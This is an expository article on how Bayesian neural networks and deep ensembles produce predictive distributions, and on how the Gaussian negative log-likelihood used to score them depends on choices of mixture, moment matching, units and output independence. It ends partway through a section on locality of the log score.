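# Scoring the predictive uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks: the Gaussian log-likelihood and its alternatives

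## How Bayesian and ensemble networks produce a predictive distribution

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers that training normally fixes at one value each. Because the weights are uncertain, the network gives a distribution over possible answers for each input, called the predictive distribution, instead of a single answer. A deep ensemble produces a similar distribution more simply, by combining the predictions of several ordinary networks trained from different random starts. Both are meant for uses where it matters how wrong a prediction is likely to be, such as medical diagnosis or autonomous driving.

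To judge such a model, researchers need a score that compares a whole distribution with the one outcome that occurred. In regression, where the target is a number or a vector of numbers, they mostly use the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the density that the model gave to the observed target, averaged over held-out test data. A lower NLL is better. Researchers very often compute the NLL they report by assuming that the target, given the input, follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution. That assumption fails when outcomes cluster around several separate values, and it is hard to check when the output has many dimensions. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to report instead, partly because they disagree about what these networks compute.

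### From one number to a distribution

An ordinary network that predicts how long a bus journey will last maps an input $x$ (route, hour, weather) to one number $\mu(x)$. Training adjusts its weights to minimise the squared error on past journeys. The network may predict 23 minutes both for a route where every journey takes 23 minutes and for one where journeys take anywhere from 10 to 40 minutes.

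The oldest remedy, from the 1990s, is a second output. The network then gives a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and training minimises the average of

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant},$$

which is the NLL of a Gaussian with that mean and variance. Nobody has to supply correct variances as training labels. For a given squared error the expression is smallest when $\sigma^2$ equals that squared error, so the second output drifts towards the typical squared error for inputs like $x$. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built their ensembles from networks of this type. They noted that a mixture or a heavy-tailed distribution could replace the Gaussian where it is too restrictive. Whatever its form, the distribution of the target given the input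 and one set of weights $w$, written $p(y \mid x, w)$, goes by the name of observation model.

A second output still leaves one kind of doubt out. Training settles on a single set of weights, and with limited data many other sets would have fitted about as well while predicting something quite different for a route with few recorded journeys. The Bayesian treatment keeps all of these sets in play. It starts from a prior $p(w)$, a distribution over the weights before any data come in, commonly a broad Gaussian around zero. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the training data $D$:

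$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}.$$

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over weights given the data. The term $p(D \mid w)$ is the product of the observation-model densities over all training pairs, so the choice of observation model affects the posterior as well as the forecast. The denominator is an integral over every possible setting of the weights, which is intractable for a network with millions of them.

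To predict, a Bayesian averages the observation model over the posterior:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s), \qquad w_s \sim p(w \mid D).$$

The integral has no closed form for a neural network, hence the average over $S$ sampled sets of weights on the right. All samples count equally in it, because probable weights already turn up more often among the samples. (Turning this average into a reported log-likelihood takes a further step, often a Gaussian one.)

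Ordinary training is the special case of Bayesian averaging in which the posterior shrinks to a spike at the single best setting of the weights. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, use this to explain when averaging should matter. If the data constrain the weights tightly, the spike approximates the posterior well and averaging changes the predictions little. But modern networks can usually represent many different functions that all fit the data well, and the average over them can then differ considerably from any one of them.

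### Where the weight samples come from

The practical problem is to get the samples $w_s$, and methods for doing so have accumulated over some thirty years.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is the most faithful method and requires the most computation. Radford Neal's work in the 1990s made it the standard for the small networks of the time. HMC treats the current weights as the position of a particle on a surface whose low places are the probable weights. It gives the particle a random push, follows its slide in small steps using the gradient over the full training set, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a test that corrects for the error of the finite steps. Repeating this produces a chain of samples, and a long enough run is guaranteed to sample from the true posterior. The denominator $p(D)$ cancels out of every step, so it never has to be computed. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues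 (2021) scaled HMC to modern networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* The number of gradient evaluations per sample is the length of the slide divided by the step size, but larger steps make the test reject more often. On an image classifier, increasing the step size from 0.00001 to 0.0005 cut the average acceptance probability from 72.2% to 12.5%. One sample can take tens of thousands of passes over the training data, and their main runs used 512 of Google's TPU chips in parallel. They offer HMC as a reference for other methods, not as something to deploy.

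Variational inference replaces sampling by optimisation. One picks a convenient family of distributions $q_\theta(w)$, usually Gaussians, and looks for the member closest to the posterior in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. The posterior is unknown, but the divergence splits into

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta \,\|\, p(w \mid D)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q_\theta \,\|\, p(w)\big) - \mathbb{E}_{q_\theta}\big[\log p(D \mid w)\big] + \log p(D),$$

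and the awkward last term does not depend on $\theta$, so training can ignore it. What remains is the usual fit to the data, averaged over sampled weights, plus a charge for moving away from the prior. In the best-known version, Bayes by Backprop (2015), every weight has its own mean and variance, which doubles the number of parameters. A 2026 textbook draft by Valdenegro-Toro, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, is frank about the drawback: training is noisy, and on large models the loss tends to blow up. A refinement called Flipout calms it somewhat by giving each example in a training batch its own random perturbation of the weights.

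Monte Carlo dropout needs almost no new code. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random selection of a network's internal activations to zero on each pass to discourage overfitting. Engineers normally switch it off for prediction, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 to leave it on, so that each pass gives a different output and the outputs of a few dozen passes serve as the samples.

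The Laplace approximation, which David MacKay applied to neural networks in the early 1990s, starts from an ordinary trained network, whose weights sit at a peak of the posterior. It fits a Gaussian there whose covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the negative log posterior, so a sharper peak gives a narrower Gaussian. For $d$ weights the curvature matrix has $d^2$ entries, so in practice people keep only its diagonal, a block structure, or the part for the last layer.

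SWAG (stochastic weight averaging, Gaussian) approximates the posterior over a network's weights with a Gaussian fitted to snapshots from training. Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, start from a trained network and continue training with a constant, fairly high learning rate, so that the weights move around the solution without settling. They take a snapshot after each epoch (one pass over the data). The average of the snapshots becomes the mean of the Gaussian. Its covariance is the average of a diagonal matrix of the weights' variances and a low-rank matrix built from the last $K$ snapshots, which records how weights move together. Sampling from this Gaussian takes little compute. The idea came from a theory in which training this way samples the posterior exactly, but Maddox and colleagues found that the theory's assumptions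 do not hold for deep networks. They instead support SWAG with experiments, which found that near one solution, in the directions in which training moves, the posterior looked close to Gaussian and the fitted Gaussian matched it well.

Deep ensembles are the simplest of these methods. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues train $M$ networks, five by default, with the same architecture and data but different random initial weights and data order. Giving each network its own resample of the data, as random forests do, made their results worse. A resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points, and the random initial weights already made the networks differ. The prediction is the equally weighted mixture $\frac{1}{M}\sum_m p(y \mid x, w_m)$, the same formula as the Bayesian average with the $M$ trained networks in place of posterior samples.

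### Which methods are Bayesian, and which are in use

HMC, variational inference, the Laplace approximation and SWAG are Bayesian by construction. Each is designed to represent a posterior, so one can ask how accurately it does so. Monte Carlo dropout is less clearly Bayesian. Gal and Ghahramani showed how to interpret it as variational inference, but Lakshminarayanan and colleagues doubted this interpretation, at least when the dropout rate is not tuned on the training data. They argued that a posterior should depend on the data, and dropout looked to them more like an ensemble whose members share weights.

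Deep ensembles were introduced as an alternative to Bayesian networks, and the method is defined without a prior or a posterior. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?* (Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, 2025) still calls them "not inherently Bayesian". One argument for this view is that Bayesian averaging assumes one setting of the weights is right and averages over several only until the data identify it, whereas a combination of models can express something that no single member can. Wilson and Izmailov answer that deep ensembles are not combinations of this kind. The ensemble members are repeated fits of one architecture, each near its own peak of the posterior, and they should converge as data accumulate, just as a Bayesian average does. Members from separate peaks also disagree more than samples from around a single peak, so each adds more to the average.

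That reply seems right about how ensembles behave, though it does not show that the posterior would weight the five peaks equally. How close an ensemble comes to the exact posterior is an empirical question. Whether ensembles are called Bayesian matters little for scoring, since they, like the other methods, produce a set of predictive densities to average. This is why benchmarks of Bayesian networks routinely include them.

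In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) describe deep ensembles as the gold standard for performance but too computationally demanding for many uses. Among less demanding methods, they name linearised Laplace approximations as the leading ones. These replace the trained network with its first-order expansion in the weights, which makes the model linear in the weights and its posterior tractable. Across regression, classification and language tasks, they found that linearising only the last layer gave uncertainty about as good as linearising the whole network, with much less computation. SWAG is also still used, for instance in *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025). Full HMC on large networks is still used only for research.

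### Splitting the variance

Each sampled set of weights gives a mean $\mu_w(x)$ and a variance $\sigma_w^2(x)$ for the target. The variance of the averaged prediction follows from the identity "mean of the square minus square of the mean". Under one set of weights the mean of $y^2$ is $\sigma_w^2 + \mu_w^2$. Averaging over the weights and subtracting the square of the overall mean gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[y \mid x, D] = \mathbb{E}_w[\sigma_w^2 + \mu_w^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_w[\mu_w]\big)^2 = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_w[\sigma_w^2]}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_w[\mu_w]}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

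This is the law of total variance. The first term is the noise that the networks predict in the data, which more training data would not remove. The second is the variance of the networks' predicted means, which should shrink as data accumulate. Valdenegro-Toro derives the split for Gaussian members, but it holds whenever the variances are finite. The identity extends to vector-valued targets, with covariance matrices in place of variances.

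Suppose three ensemble members predict the bus journey, with means of 20, 23 and 26 minutes and variances of 4, 5 and 3. The aleatoric part is the average variance, $(4+5+3)/3 = 4$. The overall mean is 23, and the epistemic part is the variance of the means, $(9+0+9)/3 = 6$. The total variance is 10, a standard deviation of about 3.2 minutes, and most of that variance comes from disagreement between the members. If all three had predicted 23 with the same variances as before, the total would have been 4. Some authors divide by $M-1$ instead of $M$ in the epistemic part, to estimate the spread over all networks one might have trained. Here that gives 9 instead of 6, so the choice matters for small ensembles.

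If each network in an ensemble predicts only a mean, the ensemble's predictive variance has no aleatoric part. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested such an ensemble on 20 points from a cubic curve with added noise, and found that the spread between its networks was a poorer guide to the error than a learned variance.

Estimates labelled epistemic and aleatoric do not always behave as those names suggest. Valdenegro-Toro trained several methods on a noisy sine curve with training sets of different sizes. The uncertainty from ensembles and Flipout fell as data were added, as epistemic uncertainty should, but the uncertainty from Monte Carlo dropout seemed to stay the same. The aleatoric output means little far from the training inputs, because the network had no data there to learn it from.

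The variance also doesn't describe the shape of the distribution. Suppose a journey takes 15 minutes on a direct bus and 31 with a missed connection, each half the time. The mean is 23 and the variance is 64. A network that outputs a Gaussian mean and variance, and had learned both perfectly, would put its highest density at 23 minutes, a duration that never occurs. Splitting the variance into aleatoric and epistemic parts would count all 64 as aleatoric.

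### Proper scores

A score takes two arguments, the forecast distribution $P$ and the observed value $y$, and returns a number $S(P, y)$. If the outcomes really follow a distribution $Q$, the expected score of forecasting $P$ is $S(P, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{Y \sim Q}[S(P, Y)]$. In the convention of Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, where lower is better, the score is proper if

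$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only when $P = Q$. A forecaster facing a proper score can never expect to gain by reporting something other than what she believes, and under a strictly proper one she expects to lose by it. The older convention, which Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, follow, treats the score as a reward and turns the inequality round.

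The logarithmic score $-\log p(y)$, whose test-set average is the NLL, is strictly proper. Forecasting $P$ when the truth is $Q$ raises the expected score by the KL divergence from $Q$ to $P$, which is zero only when the two agree. If the truth is a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, forecasting that distribution gives an average score of 1.42. Forecasting the right mean with a standard deviation of 2 raises the average to 1.74, and a standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 2.23, so the score penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

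The two-output loss above is no longer proper without its $\log \sigma^2$ term, when only the squared error divided by the variance remains. A forecaster can then bring her score as close to zero as she likes by reporting a large enough variance, so the truthful forecast scores worse than one with an enormous variance. The plain squared error of the forecast's mean is proper, because no forecast scores better than the truth, but it is not strictly proper, because every forecast with the right mean scores equally well. Valdenegro-Toro lists squared error among the scores that are not proper because he uses "proper" to mean what most statisticians call strictly proper.

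In regression, each test input usually comes with a single observed target, and the full distribution $Q$ is never observed. Even so, Waghmare and Ziegel state a theorem that the average of a strictly proper score over random pairs of input and target is smallest only for the model that gives the correct conditional distribution at (almost) every input. A strictly proper score can therefore serve as both a training loss and a test, and Lakshminarayanan and colleagues use the Gaussian NLL for both.

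A scoring rule is proper only relative to a class of admissible forecasts. The logarithmic score admits only forecasts that have a density, which a set of sampled predictions does not have by itself. Propriety also guarantees only that the true distribution gets the best expected score. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank two wrong forecasts differently, even with unlimited test data.

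## Where the Gaussian assumption enters a reported log-likelihood

A log-likelihood needs a density, and a set of sampled weights supplies one only after somebody has chosen an observation model. In regression the usual choice is a Gaussian. For a predicted mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the NLL is then the training loss of the two-output network, here with its constant written out:

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(y;\mu,\sigma^2) = \frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2) + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

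The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. When one network predicts one number, this formula fully defines "the NLL". With several sets of weights or a vector to predict, researchers have to make further choices, and in most of them they assume normality again.

### One network

Training a network on squared error implicitly assumes Gaussian noise of constant variance. If $\sigma^2$ is the same for every input, only the term $(y-\mu)^2$ depends on the weights, so minimising the NLL and minimising the sum of squared errors give the same network, as *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025) notes. Training on squared error does not provide a value for $\sigma^2$, which has no effect on the point predictions but a large effect on the log-likelihood.

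Researchers set the noise variance $\sigma^2$ in different ways. For Monte Carlo dropout, Gal and Ghahramani, in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (2015), derive the noise precision $\tau = 1/\sigma^2$ from the training settings, as $\tau = pl^2/(2N\lambda)$. Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $l$ a prior guess at how quickly the function varies, $N$ the number of training points and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay. In practice people tune $\tau$. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* (2020), for example, describes a grid search over four dropout rates and a range of values for $\tau$. Others treat the noise as known. Ghorbanian, Casaprima and Olivier (2024), in *Empowering Bayesian Neural Networks with Functional Priors through Anchored Ensembling*, predict five properties of a simulated composite material and set the noise in advance, from 0.2% of the value for one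 property to 25% for another.

If a single network has a constant predictive variance $\sigma^2$, its test NLL is lowest when $\sigma^2$ equals the mean squared error (MSE) on the test set. The NLL is then $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi e \cdot \mathrm{MSE})$, so it ranks networks exactly as the MSE does and gives no additional information about uncertainty.

A second network output for the variance lets the width of the distribution vary with the input, but the distribution is still Gaussian at every input.

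### Many networks

The predictive distribution can be non-Gaussian even when the noise around each network is Gaussian. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) gives the exact predictive density for a prior that allows only $J$ candidate settings of the inner weights. For each candidate, the last layer is an ordinary Bayesian linear regression, so the predictive density is a mixture of $J$ Gaussians. With equal prior probabilities, a component gets a large weight only if its candidate explains the training data much better than the others. Depending on the data, the mixture may be close to a single Gaussian or have several peaks.

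Some inference methods produce a single Gaussian prediction because they assume one during the computation. Wagner, Wu and Huber (2021), in *Kalman Bayesian Neural Networks for Closed-form Online Learning*, pass a mean and a variance through the network layer by layer. They acknowledge that the product of random weights and random inputs is not Gaussian, and at each layer they replace it with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. The linearised Laplace approximation instead makes the network linear in its weights. Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise then give an exactly Gaussian prediction, and the approximation lies in the linearisation.

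For ensembles, dropout and sampled posteriors, somebody has to decide how to turn $M$ Gaussians into one score. The literature has at least three answers, and papers report all of them as the negative log-likelihood or as the same quantity with its sign reversed. Write $\mu_m$ and $\sigma_m^2$ for the mean and variance from member $m$. The **mixture NLL** is the log of the averaged densities:

$$-\log\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathcal{N}(y;\mu_m,\sigma_m^2)\Big).$$

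The **moment-matched NLL** replaces the mixture by one Gaussian with the same mean and variance:

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(y;\mu_*,\sigma_*^2), \qquad \mu_*=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m, \qquad \sigma_*^2=\frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2)-\mu_*^2.$$

The **averaged member NLL** scores each member separately and averages the scores:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log \mathcal{N}(y;\mu_m,\sigma_m^2).$$

The mixture NLL follows from the Bayesian average. Gal and Ghahramani use it with the sign reversed, so that larger is better, and compute it with $\log\sum_t\exp(\cdot)$ to avoid rounding very small densities to zero. Ghorbanian and colleagues use the same expression and call it the "expected log-pointwise predictive density".

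Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the ensemble's mixture with a Gaussian of the same mean and variance, "for ease of computing quantiles and predictive probabilities". *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) does the same with five networks. Ferianc, Maji and colleagues also score a single Gaussian in *On the Effects of Quantisation on Model Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021), using the mean and variance over 20 weight samples. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) gives the matched mean and variance for an ensemble whose members are weighted unequally. Each member is itself an approximate BNN and enters the formula only through its mean and variance.

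Cherradi, Janati El Idrissi and colleagues (2026) report the averaged member NLL in *Entropic Mirror Monte Carlo*, where they test a new sampling method on the posterior of a network with 550 weights and Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1. With 500 posterior samples, their method has a test NLL of 0.129, against 0.222 for a standard gradient-based sampler and 0.202 for a diffusion-based one. The lower NLL shows that the new method's samples fit the test data better on average, but it doesn't support their reading of it as a sign of better exploration of the posterior. The averaged member NLL is a plain average of one loss per set of weights, so it is lowest when every sample is the single best set. A sampler that wrongly collapsed onto that set would score better than one that sampled the true posterior.

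Since the logarithm is concave, the mixture NLL is never higher than the averaged member NLL. The moment-matched NLL can be higher or lower than the mixture NLL. For the three-member bus ensemble, with means of 20, 23 and 26 minutes and variances of 4, 5 and 3, a journey of 23 minutes gives a mixture NLL of 2.32, a moment-matched NLL of 2.07 and an averaged member NLL of 2.48. One test point is weak evidence, but a spread of 0.4 is large compared with the differences that benchmark tables are meant to show. *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles* (2023), for example, reports NLLs between 2.94 and 3.11 for all seven methods on a dataset of concrete strengths.

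Some tables use two of the formulas. *Single Shot MC Dropout Approximation* compares ordinary Monte Carlo dropout with a shortcut that propagates a mean and variance through the network in one pass. It scores dropout by the mixture NLL and the shortcut by the NLL of a single Gaussian, on the small UCI regression datasets that are the standard benchmark in this field. The results were similar, which suggests that the predictive distributions on those datasets were not far from Gaussian. However, the shortcut also approximates the moments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian assumption.

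*Tubular Riemannian Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) gives a cleaner comparison, scoring the same linearised Laplace predictor both ways. The exact Gaussian NLL was 0.391, and an estimate from a mixture of 200 samples was 0.405. When the standard deviation of the predicted functions was cut to a fifth, the figures were 0.057 and 0.062. The Gaussian NLL is exact for this predictor, and the mixture gives a noisy estimate of it. The average of the sampled densities is unbiased, but taking its logarithm biases the NLL upwards by an amount roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples. The gap here is small beside the reported spread of about ±0.08, but it would be larger with 20 dropout passes, so mixture NLLs from different numbers of samples are not strictly comparable.

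### A target with two peaks

The three formulas give very different values in a simple case. The target is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. One member of a two-member ensemble predicts a mean of $+1$ and the other a mean of $-1$, both with the correct variance of 0.01.

Suppose the outcome falls near $+1$; the other case is symmetric. For the member on that peak, the term $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi \cdot 0.01)$ is $-1.38$. The expected squared error is 0.01, equal to the variance, so the second term adds 0.5 and the member's expected NLL is $-0.88$. The other member is 20 standard deviations away. Its expected squared error is $4 + 0.01$, so its second term is $4.01/0.02 = 200.5$ and its expected NLL is 199.1.

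- The averaged member NLL is $(-0.88 + 199.1)/2 = 99.1$.
- In the mixture the distant member contributes practically nothing, so the density is half that of the near member. Halving a density adds $\log 2 = 0.69$ to its NLL, which gives $-0.19$.
- The matched Gaussian has mean 0 and variance $0.01 + 1 = 1.01$. The first term is $\frac{1}{2}\log(2\pi \cdot 1.01) = 0.92$, and the expected squared error is again one variance, which adds 0.5. The result is 1.42.

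The ensemble's mixture is the true distribution, so no forecast can have an expected NLL below $-0.19$. The matched Gaussian has its highest density, 0.40, at zero, where the true density is below $10^{-21}$. It assigns 38% probability to outcomes between $-0.5$ and $0.5$, but only about three in ten million outcomes fall there. At the true distribution's peaks, the Gaussian's density is 0.24 and the true density is 2.0.

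A single ordinary network with one mean and one variance output would also score 1.42, because with plenty of data of this kind it learns a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. The moment-matched NLL is therefore the same for an ensemble that captures both peaks as for a network that captures neither. It is still a proper score, since a wrong mean or variance never gives a better expected score than the true values.

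Ordinary training would not produce this two-member ensemble, because each member would be trained on both kinds of outcome and would learn a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.01. All three formulas would then give 1.42, and the error would come from the members' Gaussian observation model, which would need to be replaced with a more flexible density. The example separates errors in combining the members from errors in the members themselves. In practice, the members' predictions differ mostly where data are scarce, and there the choice of formula matters even if the target has a single peak.

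When all members have the same variance $\sigma^2$, the averaged member NLL equals the NLL of a Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ centered at the ensemble's mean, plus $V/(2\sigma^2)$, where $V$ is the variance of the members' means. Disagreement between the means can therefore only raise the averaged NLL, even when it correctly indicates that the members may be wrong. In the two-peak example, the Gaussian's NLL is 49.1 and $V/(2\sigma^2)$ is 50.

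Researchers face the same choice when they measure a model's uncertainty without looking at outcomes. *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (Fishkov, Kotelevskii et al., 2025) derives uncertainty measures from scores and lists three ways to estimate the unknown true distribution from an ensemble: averaging over members, using the mixture, or replacing the mixture with a Gaussian. Under the logarithmic score, the aleatoric uncertainty of the two-peak ensemble is $-0.88$, $-0.19$ or 1.42 respectively. Averaging over members now gives the lowest of the three values, although it gave by far the highest score, because each member is very confident and its errors, which occur half the time, can't be detected without outcomes.

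### Targets with several outputs

For a target with $D$ components, the Gaussian NLL uses the vector of errors $r$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$:

$$\frac{1}{2}\Big[D\log 2\pi + \log\det\Sigma + r^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}r\Big].$$

A full covariance matrix for $D$ outputs has $D(D+1)/2$ distinct entries, which is 125,250 for 500 outputs. Most networks that predict variance therefore predict one variance per output and set the covariances to zero, which assumes that the errors are independent. The NLL then becomes a sum of one-dimensional terms.

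In *Deep Learning-Based Metamodeling of Nonlinear Stochastic Dynamic Systems*, Atila and Spence (2026) train networks to predict how buildings move in earthquakes, at 40 points on the structure in one case study and 777 in the other. The training loss uses a separate Gaussian for each output component and time step, which treats the errors as independent. This is hard to believe, because the floors of a swaying building move together. When Atila and Spence turn the predictions back into a movement over time, they draw one random number per sample and use it for every output and time step to keep the curves smooth, which makes the errors perfectly correlated. The variances they report, one per output and time step, do not show which assumption is closer to the truth.

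If two Gaussian errors have correlation $\rho$ and both forecast variances are correct, treating the errors as independent raises the expected NLL by $-\frac{1}{2}\log(1-\rho^2)$, or 0.83 nats at $\rho = 0.9$. With 40 outputs and a correlation of 0.9 between every pair, the increase is 43 nats.

*Long-Range Distillation* (2025) uses a full covariance for linear climate forecasts in a space of 500 spatial patterns. It estimates the matrix once from the training errors, so the matrix does not change with the input. It also splits the NLL into two parts. The first depends only on the size of the held-out errors. The second is the KL divergence between a Gaussian with the covariance of those errors and a Gaussian with the estimated covariance. This divergence is zero only if the two covariances are equal, which is impossible for a diagonal estimate when the held-out errors are correlated.

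The order of operations also matters with an ensemble. Even if each member assumes independent errors, the ensemble can represent dependence between outputs, because the members' means can vary together. Suppose the two-peak target has a second component that always shares the sign of the first and has its own noise. One member predicts $(+1,+1)$ and the other $(-1,-1)$. The expected NLLs are as follows.

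| Calculation | One output | Two linked outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture NLL of the whole vector | −0.19 | −1.07 |
| Mixture NLL of each output, then summed | −0.19 | −0.38 |
| Moment-matched NLL, full covariance | 1.42 | 0.88 |
| Moment-matched NLL, one variance per output | 1.42 | 2.85 |
| Averaged member NLL | 99.1 | 198.2 |

Scoring each output separately lowers the log-likelihood by $\log 2$ for every output after the first, because it treats the outputs' signs as independent. With 40 linked outputs, the loss is 27 nats. The matched Gaussian with a full covariance scores better than the one without, since it includes the correlation between outputs, but its peak is still at $(0,0)$. Ghorbanian and colleagues preserve the dependence between outputs both by scoring the whole vector under the mixture and by computing a full covariance matrix from the ensemble, even though they assume independent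 noise.

### Units, constants and averages

A density is a probability per unit of the target, so its value depends on the unit. Dividing the target by 10 puts the same probability on an interval a tenth as long, so the density rises by a factor of 10 and the NLL falls by $\log 10 = 2.30$. The two-peak ensemble then has peaks at $\pm 0.1$ and noise of 0.01. It is the same forecast in different units, but its mixture NLL falls from $-0.19$ to $-2.49$ and its moment-matched NLL from 1.42 to $-0.88$. For a vector of $D$ outputs, all divided by 10, the NLL falls by $2.30D$.

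An NLL depends on the units of the target, so it can be negative, and its size means little on its own. In the benchmark table of *Deep Gaussian Mixture Ensembles*, deep ensembles have an NLL of 3.06 on Concrete and $-1.20$ on Kin8nm, a simulated robot arm. Rescaling the targets by a factor of about 70 would change the NLL by the same amount. Concrete strengths run to tens of megapascals and the Kin8nm targets are of the order of one, so the gap probably has more to do with units than with how well the ensembles predict.

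Many researchers standardise targets before training by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation $s$. The NLL in the original units equals the NLL on standardised targets plus $\log s$, so the two can be compared only after adding this term. Standardising doesn't change the difference between two methods scored on the same data in the same units, so it doesn't change rankings within one dataset. Rankings based on an average over several datasets are also preserved, but only if every method uses the same scaling on each dataset.

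Dropping the constant $\frac{1}{2}\log 2\pi$ lowers the NLL by 0.92 per output, which doesn't affect training but is misleading when results are compared in a table. Ferianc and colleagues include it, Atila and Spence leave it out of their training loss, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* writes an unspecified constant $C$. The formula in the appendix to *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* writes the error as a vector norm but has the constants for a single output, so they must be multiplied by $D$ for $D$ outputs.

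Reported log-likelihoods also differ in how they are summed or averaged. Ghorbanian and colleagues sum over the test set, so their best result of 155, on 50 test points, corresponds to an average NLL of about $-3.1$ for each vector of five outputs. *Gaussian Mixture Copula Processes for Irregular Time Series* (2026), whose series have varying numbers of target points, reports a joint NLL, averaged within each series and then over series, and a marginal NLL, averaged over all points pooled together. The two reported values differ even for a model that treats the points as independent, where the joint NLL is an average of marginal ones. If a series of 2 points has an NLL of 1 per point and a series of 8 points has an NLL of 3 per point, averaging by series gives 2 and pooling gives 2.6.

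### Why classification is different

A classifier gives a probability to each of $K$ classes, and its NLL, also called the cross-entropy, is minus the log of the probability of the correct class. Using a categorical distribution involves no assumption about shape, because every distribution over $K$ classes is categorical. A classifier can give two classes 0.5 each, without having to put its highest probability on a third class between them.

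An average of categorical distributions is itself categorical, so there is no need to replace the mixture with something simpler. In one paper, Ferianc and colleagues reduce the weight samples to a mean and variance and score a Gaussian for regression, but for classification they average the class probabilities and score those, which is exactly the mixture NLL. Class probabilities also have no units, and their NLL cannot fall below zero and needs no constant.

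An ensemble's NLL can still be ambiguous, because it depends on whether the members' probabilities are averaged before taking the log. Suppose two members assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 to a class, with the rest on a second class, and each class is correct half the time. Averaging the probabilities first gives an NLL of 0.69, while averaging the members' separate NLLs gives 2.31. The independence assumption also returns when a network labels many things at once, such as every pixel of an image.

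## The case for keeping the Gaussian log-likelihood

Most arguments for the log-likelihood apply to any predictive density, so the Gaussian form needs a separate defence. The best one does not require the data to be Gaussian.

### What a lower expected NLL means

Let $q(y \mid x)$ be the true density of the target and $p(y \mid x)$ the forecast. Adding and subtracting $\log q$ inside the expected score gives

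$$\mathbb{E}[-\log p(y \mid x)] = \mathbb{E}[-\log q(y \mid x)] + \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The first term on the right is the entropy of the target, averaged over inputs, and it doesn't depend on the forecast. The second is the KL divergence from the truth to the forecast, also averaged over inputs. If two models are evaluated on the same data, the gap between their expected NLLs therefore equals the gap between their divergences, and the model with the lower expected NLL has the smaller divergence. The entropy is unknown, so a single NLL doesn't show how far a model is from the truth.

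The expectation is also unknown, but the average over a test set estimates it. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, explain that this requires test points drawn independently from the true distribution and a finite expected score. The test average then converges to the expected score by the law of large numbers, even if the model is badly wrong. By contrast, an error bar that a network computes from its own posterior is only as good as the network's assumptions.

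The standard error of the average is $\hat\sigma/\sqrt{N}$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ individual scores, and the average plus or minus two standard errors is an approximate 95% interval. Even for a perfect Gaussian forecast, the individual scores have a standard deviation of 0.71 nats. A popular benchmark dataset on yachts has 308 rows, so a 10% test set has about 31, and the interval for such a forecast is roughly ±0.25 nats.

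Deshpande and colleagues count one model as better only when the two models' intervals do not overlap. That is stricter than necessary, because both models are scored on the same points and a difficult point tends to be difficult for both. Suppose again that the true standard deviation is 1 and that two Gaussian forecasts have the right mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2. Their expected NLLs are 1.42 and 1.74. With 25 test points, the separate intervals would typically be about 1.42 ± 0.28 and 1.74 ± 0.07, which overlap. The interval for the point-by-point difference would typically be about 0.32 ± 0.21, which excludes zero.

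### Locality and the likelihood ratio

The NLL depends on a forecast only through its density at the outcome that occurred, a property called locality. If a bus journey takes 23 minutes and two forecasts both give that duration a density of 0.02 per minute, they get the same score, even if one peaks at 25 minutes and the other at 60.

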